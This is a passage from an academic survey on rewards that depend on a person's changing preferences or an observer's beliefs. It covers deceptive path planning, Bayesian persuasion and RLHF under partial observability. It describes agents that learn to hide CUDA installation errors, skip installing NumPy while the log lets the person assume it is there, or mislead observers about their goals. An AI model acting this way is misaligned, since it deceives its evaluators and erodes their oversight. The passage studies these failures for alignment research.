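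The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise, which he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution. As Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, summarise it, a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. For the recommender, give the original person a weight of $w$ and the changed person $1-w$, and let both score every step. An ordinary item is then worth $w$, and a provocative one is worth

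$$-3w + 2(1-w) = 2 - 5w.$$

Ordinary items score higher whenever $w$ is above one third, however long the run. This improves on real-time reward, because the agent can't make influence more rewarding just by waiting long enough.

The result depends on fixing the weights in advance, however. The changed person exists only if the recommender creates them, and it isn't clear that they should have a say in whether it does. If each version instead gets a weight equal to the share of the run it occupies, always showing ordinary items earns $H$ again, since the changed person never exists. Always showing provocative items gives the original person a weight of $1/H$ and earns

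$$H\left[\frac{1}{H}(-3) + \frac{H-1}{H}(2)\right] = 2H-5,$$

exactly the real-time total. The agent can once more gain by changing the person early, because that gives more weight to the version that likes what it shows.

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason not to rely entirely on the original person's evaluation either. She argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and change who they are. A pupil who has never learned an instrument is poorly placed to judge a life with one. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tying someone to their current values could prevent the experiences through which values often change. But people who have been through such an experience aren't automatically better judges, since Bob would also report that he now sees things he couldn't see before.

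Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because parents, teachers and friends help changing people in acceptable ways without a unifying theory. A parent can also see much more of a child's situation than a reward function includes, and is usually held responsible for the result over many years.

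### Judging the change itself

Some recent work distinguishes good from bad influence by how the change comes about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may be right to ignore. There is more reason to follow a person who has deliberated over all the information in front of them than one who hasn't. In training, reweighting a person's feedback could suit legitimate change, while noise-tolerant methods suit judgements that vary at random.

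Designers therefore need to know why someone's answers changed, and they may not be able to work this out from the answers alone. This is harder when the AI system itself may have caused the change. Giving more weight to someone's latest judgements brings the objective closer to final reward, which is sensible if the person thought the matter through but risky if the system's persuasion changed their mind.

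Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer the most developed reply to the dynamic-reward MDP. They accept that preferences change, but find ParetoUD so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and think designers should govern how it happens. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They also separate the person's preferences, $\theta_t$, from the person's beliefs about the world, $b_t$. The agent maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole run, subject to five constraints that they call meta-preferences.

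| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{coh}(\theta_t,s_t) \le \varepsilon_{coh}$: limited conflict between the layers |
| Reflective endorsement | $D_{refl}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{refl}$: limited regret about the run $\tau$ at the end |
| Bounded influence | $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$ and $\Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{max}$: limited distance from a baseline course of preferences |
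| Epistemic integrity | $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$: no expected increase in factual error in beliefs that shape preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula: keep the person's options open when their preferences are unclear |

The epistemic integrity constraint forbids conspiracy theories, because they make Bob's beliefs less accurate, but allows violin lessons. The scores alone couldn't separate these two cases, because the reward functions left out a fact about the world that the model now includes. The constraint doesn't apply to provocative items that are accurate, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately limit it to factual error and exclude moral disagreement.

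Some of the other constraints are weaker than they look. Reflective endorsement depends on the person's judgment at the end of the run, so a successful conversion satisfies both it and final reward, as with Bob the conspiracy theorist, who has no regrets. Inner coherence limits conflicts such as that between a craving for fast food and a commitment to health, but the formula doesn't determine which should give way. Alice's assistant could therefore satisfy it by soothing her until the commitment faded. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the practical choices to serve the deeper commitment, but the symmetric measures of disagreement they suggest don't encode that priority.

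Bounded influence would catch the assistant if Alice's preferences moved far enough from the baseline. Its formula has a gap of its own, though:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

This measure of influence compares the average preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. Suppose a system pushes a moderate voter to the far left or the far right with equal probability. If one number represents the voter's politics, the average hasn't moved and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' constraint compares entire probability distributions, so it would detect the change.

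The result depends even more on the choice of baseline here. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. With a human tutor as the baseline, an AI tutor that gives violin lessons has no measured influence, while one that leaves the pupil playing games has a lot. Most people probably want this result, but it follows from the designer's view that pupils should have tutors and that recommender users should get ordinary content.

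Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this. They say that their five constraints aren't uniquely correct, that no intervention can be the wrong baseline for someone with an addiction, and that deciding which changes are improvements requires further normative commitments. They present the framework as a sketch and leave the distance measures and the limits open. Its main advantage over a single objective is that a designer has to write down separately how much change, regret and error is acceptable, so other people can dispute the figures.

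Tomašev and colleagues extend the question from one person to a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a model $M$ of its user's values $V$ and closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between them at each step. The user's values in turn move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the assistant's model, and a fraction $w$ of the way towards $E$, the values that best suit current social conditions. The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of other people. Without those two, and with $E$ moving at a constant speed $v$, the rules imply that a user's values settle at a distance behind $E$ of

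$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $w = 0.1$ and no assistant, the user's values lag 10 steps behind conditions. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.1$ that learns slowly ($\lambda = 0.05$) increases the lag to 30 steps, while one that learns ten times as fast increases it only to 12. An assistant that never updates its model acts much like one with the initial-reward objective. If $\alpha = w$, the user's values then move only half as fast as conditions do, and the gap keeps growing. The user may not notice, because in this model people rely on an assistant as long as its picture of their values is accurate, even if both the picture and the values have fallen behind conditions.

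Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. But they assume in their model's rules that an assistant pulls people towards their own past values, so the model shows what would follow from such a pull, not that real assistants exert it. An assistant that updates quickly would also follow a user it had itself led astray. Falling behind counts as a loss in the model because $E$ defines which values suit the times, but people who disagree about Bob, Diana or the violin pupil disagree about what $E$ should be.

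## Rewards that depend on what an observer believes

A belief can be true or false, but no fact settles whether a pupil ought to come to love the violin. If a self-driving car earns reward when a pedestrian believes it has noticed them, a designer can at least check whether the car has noticed them. It is harder to determine when an agent can raise such a reward by changing the belief without changing the facts.

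### Showing a goal and hiding it

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, start from a car approaching a crosswalk. The quickest plan is to drive up fast and brake late, which may frighten a pedestrian who doesn't know that the car will stop. A car that takes the pedestrian's belief into account may slow down earlier. Their observer-aware MDP keeps the states, actions, transitions and discount factor of an ordinary MDP and adds three things:

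- a set of types $\Theta$, which are possible facts about the agent, such as its goal or what it can do;
- a function $B$ that gives the observer's belief $b$, a probability for each type, after any history of states and actions;
- a reward $R(s,a,b)$ that depends on the state, the action and the observer's belief.

In the dynamic-reward MDP, $\Theta$ stood for the person's mental states. Here it stands for facts about the agent, and $b$ is the mental state of the observer, who only watches. The agent knows $B$, so it can calculate what the observer believes at every step, whereas the robot of Tsoi and colleagues had to estimate trust from cues.

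For $B$, Miura and Zilberstein mostly use a model of how people infer goals that the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2009. The observer assumes that an agent with goal $\theta$ tends to choose actions that serve it:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,\theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a)\big).$$

$Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ is the best return available after action $a$ if the goal is $\theta$. A higher $\beta$ means the observer expects fewer mistakes. After seeing an action, the observer uses $\hat\pi$ to update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule.

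In one of their mazes, the agent is heading for either A or B. At the start, the observer expects a step south with probability 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. If the observer initially considers A and B equally likely, seeing the agent step south raises the probability they assign to A from 0.5 to $0.08/0.13 \approx 0.62$. Although the step is a detour, an agent heading for A might take it to make its goal clear, and an agent heading for B might take it to mislead the observer.

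The reward determines which of these the agent tries to do. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, write it as a weighted sum of a task part and a belief part,

$$R(s,a,b) = \lambda R_{task}(s,a) + (1-\lambda) R_{belief}(b).$$

If $\theta^*$ is the agent's true goal and $b(\theta^*)$ is the observer's belief in it, the reward $R_{belief} = b(\theta^*)$ produces legible behaviour, which makes the goal easy to recognise. Using $-b(\theta^*)$ instead produces deceptive behaviour. With two possible goals, lowering the observer's belief in the true one is the same as raising their belief in the false one. An agent can also be rewarded for the observer's uncertainty, but then it might do best by standing still, so the task part of the reward has to keep it moving.

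This is a clear example of influential inseparability, since a planner needs the same model of the observer to inform them as to mislead them. But an agent with the reward $b(\theta^*)$ gains nothing by hiding its goal. Deception is a greater danger when the designer chooses the target belief without regard to whether it is true. Miura and Zilberstein describe a robot that shows it can handle an oddly shaped block by picking it up and putting it down before starting work. A manufacturer could just as easily reward the belief "this robot is capable" for every robot it sells, whether or not the robot is capable. Even a capable robot may keep picking up the block to strengthen that belief unless it is also rewarded for looking purposeful.

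### Observers who see only part of what happens

The observer in these examples sees every state. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops this assumption. The observer receives only signals, while the agent knows the full state and which signals the observer has received. The fact the observer forms a belief about can also change over time, so it can be the agent's next action instead of a fixed goal. The observer maintains a belief about the state of the world, as an agent in a POMDP would, and uses it to form a belief about the fact.

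In the maze used by Lepers and colleagues, the agent heads for one of three goals, and the observer can see only one row of cells. On its way to the left-hand goal, the agent enters the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times, because each sighting raises the observer's belief in that goal. These detours increased the cost of the journey from 0.13 to 0.15 for the left-hand goal, and from 0.11 to 0.18 for the middle goal. Like Miura and Zilberstein in 2021, Lepers and colleagues tested their plans only against a formula for the observer, so it isn't known whether people would read the movements as intended. They might well conclude that the agent was broken.

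In another maze, an agent rewarded only for being predictable never reached its goal. It kept choosing "down" out of the observer's sight, and the observer kept predicting "down" correctly while believing that the agent was somewhere else. Adding a penalty for every move solved the problem.

Such plans are hard to compute because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards, depending on what the observer saw earlier. Standard MDP methods that store one value per state therefore don't work. Lepers and colleagues restore the Markov property by planning over pairs of a state and an observer's belief, but there are infinitely many beliefs. POMDPs have this difficulty too, but their expected reward is a linear function of the agent's own belief, which gives the value function a simple shape that algorithms can use. An observer-aware reward may be nonlinear, for example if it measures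 the distance from an ideal belief, and the best achievable value can jump after a tiny change in the belief.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that when the observer uses Bayes' rule, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy reaches a given return within a fixed number of steps. Such problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for all of them. In the proof, the observer's belief records the agent's past choices, and the reward depends on whether those choices together satisfy a complicated logical formula. In all but one of the test problems, approximate search improved on the policy that ignores the observer, and in the remaining one that policy was already the best.

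### An older theory of payoffs that depend on beliefs

Economists were studying such rewards decades earlier. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, let a player's payoff depend on both how a game ends and what the player believed at the start. For instance, a passenger feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than she thinks he expects, and each dollar she falls short feels like losing $2. If she thinks he expects $3, tipping $3 leaves her $3 worse off, while tipping $2 or $4 leaves her the equivalent of $4 worse off.

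*Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory to beliefs that change during play and to other people's beliefs. In one of its games, Ann can trust Bob with money. He gets 2 if he shares it. If he grabs it, he gets 4 minus his guilt, which is 5 times the probability he thinks she assigned to his sharing. Ann would only trust him if she thought he was at least 50% likely to share. Bob infers this when she trusts him, so he expects at most $4 - 2.5 = 1.5$ from grabbing and prefers to share. Ann has changed Bob's payoff from grabbing by changing his belief, without misleading him.

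A patient's beliefs matter to a doctor who cares about her anxiety as well as her health. If the most appropriate treatment would reveal how ill she is, he has some reason to prescribe a different one.

Game theorists often assume an equilibrium, in which the players predict each other's strategies correctly. In an observer-aware MDP, the designer supplies $B$, so the observer may be wrong about how the agent behaves. Whether the agent gains reward by influencing the observer depends heavily on whether the observer knows the agent's policy.

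### When the observer knows the policy

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, for example by deciding which tests to order, and must report its result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

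The table compares four investigations that all report every guilty defendant as guilty but differ in how often they report an innocent one as guilty. In the last column, the judge wrongly assumes that 10% of innocent defendants are reported as guilty, whatever the true figure.

| Innocent defendants reported guilty | All defendants reported guilty | Average belief in guilt, judge knows the policy | Convictions, judge knows the policy | Average belief in guilt, judge assumes 10% |
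|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.30 | 37% | 0.30 |
| 3/7 (43%) | 60% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.49 |
| All | 100% | 0.30 | 0% | 0.81 |

Suppose that the prosecutor's reward is simply the judge's belief in guilt, a number from 0 to 1. If she knows the policy, no investigation raises this reward on average. To see why, let $\mu_0(\omega)$ be the prior probability of a fact $\omega$, let $\pi(x \mid \omega)$ be the probability of report $x$ if $\omega$ is true, and let $P(x)$ be the overall probability of that report. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief after report $x$ is

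$$\mu_x(\omega) = \frac{\pi(x \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{P(x)}.$$

Averaging over the reports cancels $P(x)$:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\mu_x(\omega) = \mu_0(\omega)\sum_x \pi(x \mid \omega) = \mu_0(\omega).$$

Because the expected posterior equals the prior, a reward of the form $c + k\,\mu(\omega)$, with $c$ and $k$ fixed, has the expected value $c + k\,\mu_0(\omega)$ whatever the prosecutor does.

An agent's actions can also change the facts, and an observer who knows the agent's policy takes this into account too. If a robot's policy leads it to grasp the object 80% of the time, the observer will, on average, assign a probability of 0.8 to the robot having grasped it. The robot can raise that average only by grasping the object more often, so with this ideal observer, rewarding the belief is as good as rewarding the fact.

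The result concerns an average over all cases, so it doesn't rule out gains in a particular case. For example, a prosecutor who already knows that a defendant is guilty expects a thorough investigation to raise the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt. Legible behaviour increases the reward for the same reason. The reward $b(\theta^*)$ is the observer's belief in whichever goal is true, so its coefficients depend on that goal, and giving the observer more information raises the reward on average.

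People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but some departures from it don't benefit the agent. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) models a driver who only partly trusts a signal, and whose updated belief is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. Averaged over the possible signals, that belief still equals the prior, so the agent gains nothing from the driver's caution. It would gain if people gave more weight to good news than to bad.

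The two sides must also start from the same prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara) studies what happens when they don't. For example, a prosecutor who thinks half the defendants are guilty would expect full disclosure to raise the judge's average belief from 0.3 to 0.5. If the prosecutor is right, the judge's belief also becomes more accurate.

The assumption that the observer knows the policy is likely to fail first. Kamenica (2019) restricts the theory to decision makers who understand how the information they receive is produced. Few people know how a robot chooses its movements. If the policy comes from training, even its developers may not be able to describe it, and further training changes it.

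### A reward with a threshold

Now suppose that the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, and a fully accurate one leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The best investigation for the prosecutor reports 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty. The share of defendants it reports as guilty is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6,$$

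and half of these are guilty. The judge's belief is then exactly 0.5 and she convicts, so 60% of defendants go to prison although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

The prosecutor can't do better. Every conviction requires a belief in guilt of at least 0.5, and the average belief has to stay at 0.3, so at most $0.3/0.5 = 60\%$ of cases can end in conviction. The prosecutor reaches this limit by making the judge just sure enough to convict in as many cases as possible and certain of innocence in the rest.

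No one has deceived the judge, but the investigation hasn't helped her either. She reaches the right verdict for the 30% of defendants who are guilty and the 40% whom the investigation clears, so she is right 70% of the time. She would have done equally well by acquitting everyone without any evidence. A fully accurate investigation would have made her right every time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best if the reward is a convex function of the observer's belief, and no disclosure is best if it is concave. For example, if the observer's initial belief is 0.3, a reward equal to the square of the belief is 0.09 with no disclosure and averages 0.3 with full disclosure. A reward equal to the square root is about 0.55 with no disclosure and also averages 0.3 with full disclosure.

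Thresholds are common because people have to act on their beliefs. A user presses "like" or doesn't, and a person working with a robot arm lets it continue or steps in. If an agent's reward depends on what a person does, the agent can have a reason to shape what that person learns, even if the person updates their beliefs perfectly.

The prosecutor's advantage is fragile, however, because the best investigation makes the judge only just confident enough to convict. Robertson finds that the prosecutor gains even from a judge who is extremely averse to losses, provided he doesn't underestimate her aversion. Suppose she convicts only if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. A prosecutor who knows this can still get convictions in a third of cases, but one who designs the investigation for a threshold of 0.5 gets none, which is worse than full disclosure.

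*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior but faces a judge who does. If the true rate of guilt were 25%, a report of guilt from the investigation with the 3/7 error rate would raise the judge's belief only to about 0.44, and she would again acquit everyone. Partial trust in the report has a similar effect. If the prior is 30% and she gives a weight of 0.8 to the report and 0.2 to her prior, a report of guilt raises her belief only to 0.46. If she gave the report a weight below about 0.29, even a fully accurate investigation couldn't persuade her to convict.

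An agent that learns by trial and error could find the threshold without knowing any of these figures. But its policy changes as it learns, so the weakest assumption is again that the observer knows the policy.

Peng and colleagues try to ensure this knowledge by having a self-driving car commit publicly to a random signalling scheme. At an intersection, the car sometimes nudges forward to suggest that it is about to go, which makes the other driver more careful. If it always nudged, drivers would soon learn to ignore the signal. The scheme eliminated collisions in simulation, where the drivers updated their beliefs by the assumed rule. A real driver would have to know how often the car nudges when it intends to go and when it intends to stop, and few drivers would look up those rates.

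### When the observer misjudges the policy

Return to the prosecutor whose reward is the judge's belief itself, but let the judge assume that the investigation reports only 10% of innocent defendants as guilty. After a report of guilt, her belief is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.81.$$

The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is 0.81 after a report of guilt and 0 after a report of innocence. If the investigation in fact reports 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty, she hears "guilty" in 60% of cases, and her average belief is $0.6 \times 0.81 \approx 0.49$. The prosecutor's best policy is to report everyone as guilty, which raises the average to 0.81. So the prosecutor gains even though the reward is linear and the judge applies Bayes' rule correctly. A perfectly accurate investigation would produce an average of only 0.24, because she would allow for errors that it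 doesn't make.

Similarly, the evaluators who saw the robot appear to grasp an object it was not holding judged the image as if the robot had not positioned its gripper to create that appearance.

The observer in an observer-aware MDP usually makes this kind of mistake by design. Under the standard model, the observer expects the agent to pursue its goal without knowing that anyone is watching. If agents heading for A and for B both step south at the start of the maze, the observer gives A a probability of 0.62 each time, even when the two goals are equally common. Miura and Zilberstein point out that an observer who suspected manipulation might take a move towards one goal as a sign that the agent is heading for the other. Their framework allows for such an observer, but the designer then has to model how the observer reasons about the agent.

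The prosecutor gains this way only as long as the judge stays mistaken. She expects reports of guilt in 37% of cases, so ten in a row should make her suspicious. If the prosecutor kept to 37% to avoid notice, the judge's average belief would return to 0.30. In general, when each report comes as often as the observer expects, her average belief equals her prior, even if she never learns who was guilty. She could still be wrong about individual defendants, because the prosecutor could report the expected number as guilty but pick the wrong people. An observer who meets an agent only once has no frequencies to compare.

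In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that tries to hide its destination from an observer who learns from past journeys. After each journey, the observer receives the full route and the true destination. Existing deception methods, which plan against a fixed observer, became much less effective over repeated journeys. But an agent that Cao and colleagues trained to anticipate the observer's learning continued to deceive it. An observer who learns can therefore still be deceived, even when it always finds out the truth afterwards, and a user who never hears about a robot's near-collisions has much less to learn from.

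## Learning a reward from a person who sees only part of what happened

The designer of an observer-aware MDP deliberately makes the reward depend on the observer's belief, but RLHF can create the same dependence unintentionally. For example, when evaluators judged the grasping robot from video clips, the fitted reward partly measured how convincing a clip looked.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened. The paper is concerned with language-model assistants that may read web pages or run programs out of the user's sight before the user rates the result.

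### How RLHF comes to reward appearances

Let $\vec s$ be a run, meaning the whole sequence of states, and let $G(\vec s)$ be its return under the person's true reward function. The person sees only the observations $O(\vec s)$. From these they form a belief $B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))$, which gives a probability to each run that might have taken place, and they judge the run by the return they expect under that belief:

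$$G_{obs}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s')\big].$$

When the person compares two runs, the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for preferences still applies, but with $G_{obs}$ in place of the true return. The learning system wrongly assumes that the person saw everything. From how often people prefer one run to another, it can work out the difference between the two runs' scores, so with enough comparisons it learns $G_{obs}$ up to a constant and treats it as $G$. The agent then maximises

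$$J_{obs}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s \sim \pi}\big[G_{obs}(\vec s)\big]$$

instead of the true expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s \sim \pi}[G(\vec s)]$.

The derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given run always looks the same to the person, although different runs may look alike. According to Lang and colleagues, the result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

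The belief $B$ doesn't depend on the agent's policy. If the person knew the policy and applied Bayes' rule, $J_{obs}$ would equal $J$, for the same reason that no investigation could raise the average belief of a judge who knew how it worked.

An evaluator who knows about the problem can't always correct for it by scoring differently. In a version of one of the paper's examples, an agent can leave a machine visibly broken, fake a repair that always looks successful, or attempt a real repair that visibly fails one time in ten. The person can't tell a fake repair from a successful real one. If they score "looks repaired" above "looks broken", faking gets the highest average score because it never looks broken, and if they score it lower, leaving the machine broken does. No way of scoring the two observations makes the real repair the agent's best choice.

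### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To classify what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error and the underestimation error of a run:

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{obs}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\big), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec s) - G_{obs}(\vec s)\big).$$

Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be the average amounts by which people overestimate and underestimate the runs that a policy $\pi$ produces. The policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{obs}$, meaning that people overestimate it more and it looks better overall. It shows overjustification relative to the reference policy if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$, meaning that people underestimate it less but it achieves less.

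The second failure is less intuitive, because it may involve giving the person accurate information. Lang and colleagues give the analogy of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Going through last week's work for the full hour would tell the advisor more about it, but leave no time for planning.

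Their main theorem compares a policy $\pi_{obs}$, which is optimal for $J_{obs}$ but not for $J$, with a policy $\pi^*$, which is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{obs}$. If observations are deterministic, $\pi_{obs}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof starts from the fact that for any run, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{obs} - G$, since at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over runs gives

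$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{obs}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

By assumption, $\pi_{obs}$ has a higher $J_{obs}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the right-hand side is larger for $\pi_{obs}$. The left-hand side must be larger too, which means that

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{obs}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{obs})\big] > 0.$$

At least one bracket is therefore positive. If the first is positive, people overestimate $\pi_{obs}$ more, and since $\pi_{obs}$ also looks better, it shows deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, people underestimate $\pi_{obs}$ less, and since $\pi_{obs}$ also achieves less, it shows overjustification.

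The theorem requires that $\pi^*$ not also be optimal for $J_{obs}$, although a restatement in the paper's appendix omits this condition. Suppose an honest policy has a true return of 5 and an apparent return of 5, while a second policy has a true return of 3 but also appears to return 5. If no policy looks better, RLHF can select either one. Yet the second policy meets the definition of neither failure, because it doesn't look better than the honest policy and people don't underestimate either policy's return. The condition applies only to the reference policy, so the theorem still holds if another truly optimal policy is also optimal for $J_{obs}$.

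### Hidden errors and needless logs

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then decides what to do about CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The person sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns 10 more, and a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can add a suffix to the installation command that keeps error messages out of the log. Hiding a failure loses a further $r$ points, because the person dislikes having errors hidden from them. Successes appear in the log either way.

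If a log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The person's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. The table uses a setting that Lang and colleagues tested, with a 50% chance that CUDA installs, a suspicion of 0.5 and $r = 1$.

| After the drivers | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
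|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The person estimates the return of a silent log as $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$, and the return of an honest log of a failure as −4. Hiding errors makes every failure look better, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, because the apparent return rises from 3.5 to 4.5 while the true return falls.

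In general, the agent gains by hiding when the evaluator rates a silent log above a visible failure, which happens when the evaluator's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$. For $r = 1$ the threshold is 0.83, so an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not can still reward hiding. If hiding lost 20 points instead of 1, a suspicion above 0.2 would be enough to remove the incentive to hide.

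But more suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so that the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. With a suspicion of 0.9, the person values a silent log at −4.4, and RLHF selects an installation with full logging, whose true return is −2.5. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the full log shows that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues class this as overjustification. With a suspicion below 0.83, the agent would attempt the installation and hide any errors instead. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because if the agent tries to install CUDA and hides any errors, a failure leaves the same log as stopping would, and a success leaves a better one.

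In a second example, the agent has installed Python and may add NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time the default is to log only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in the log. A "verbose" option logs success at a length the person would rather not read. Success adds 5 points, or 4 with the long log, and failure subtracts 1. The relevant mental state is now trust, the probability the person assigns to NumPy having been installed successfully when the log mentions only Python. The figures below assume a 50% chance of success and leave out the points for Python.

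| After Python | True return | Apparent return, trust 0.9 | Apparent return, trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy, default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If trust is above 0.3, RLHF teaches the agent to skip installing NumPy and let the person assume that it is there. Below 0.3, the agent learns to install NumPy with the long log, which lowers the true return by half a point but shows the person that it did the work. Installing with the default log never looks best to the person, because skipping the install produces the same log as a successful install, without the risk of a visible failure.

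The trusting case also shows that the two definitions don't fit their names perfectly. The agent that skips NumPy clearly shows deceptive inflation, but it also counts as overjustifying, because the person sometimes underestimates the quiet installation and never underestimates an agent that does nothing. The definition of overjustification requires less underestimation and a lower true return, but it doesn't require one to cause the other.

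Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training small reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The learned policies switched at the predicted level of suspicion in the first example. They mostly did so in the second, but in four settings the agent used verbose logging where the theory predicted skipping. No people took part in the experiments, though other researchers have found similar behaviour in language models trained on human feedback.

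### What feedback leaves open when the belief is known

The failure comes partly from the learning system falsely assuming that the person saw everything. If the system instead knows exactly what the person would believe after each set of observations, it can treat their answers as judgements of what they believed had happened.

Collect these beliefs in a matrix $\mathbf B$, with one row for each possible set of observations and one column for each run. Multiplying $\mathbf B$ by the returns $G$ gives the return that the person expects after each set of observations. The person's choices depend on $G$ only through $\mathbf B G$, so if some other function $G'$ satisfies $\mathbf B G' = 0$, adding it to $G$ changes none of their answers. But returns must also be sums of rewards for individual states. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward function into returns. Lang and colleagues prove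 that even unlimited comparisons leave the return function undetermined by a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy, and by any member of

$$\ker \mathbf B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

the set of functions that $\mathbf B$ maps to zero and that some reward function can produce. They call this set the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the person's answers determine the best policy.

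The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely the person thinks each case is. If the person considers both equally likely, a reward of 10 for each produces the same feedback as 110 for success with suppressed errors and −90 for success with normal logging. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors, even though the learning system modelled the person's belief perfectly.

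In the NumPy example, the system can determine the reward unambiguously, even though the person can't tell a quiet success from a skipped installation. From runs the person can identify, such as those with visible failures, the system can calculate that skipping adds nothing to the score. If trust is 0.5 and the ambiguous log is worth 2.5 points, a quiet success must be worth $2.5 / 0.5 = 5$. This works because rewards attach to states, so what the system learns about a state in one run applies to others.

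Lang and colleagues compared this kind of learning, using the simulated evaluator's actual beliefs, with standard RLHF in four settings where standard RLHF failed. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, but in one of those three some ambiguity about the return function remained, and they attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than maximising what looks good to the evaluator. A correct belief model therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement unless the ambiguity vanishes or the learning method has some other way to choose safely among the return functions that remain.

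In practice, any model of a person's beliefs will contain errors. For cases without ambiguity, Lang and colleagues show that a small enough error $\rho$ in the belief matrix leads to a limited error in the inferred return function $\tilde G$:

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\; Q\big(\|(M^{T}M)^{-1}\|,\; \|M\|\big).$$

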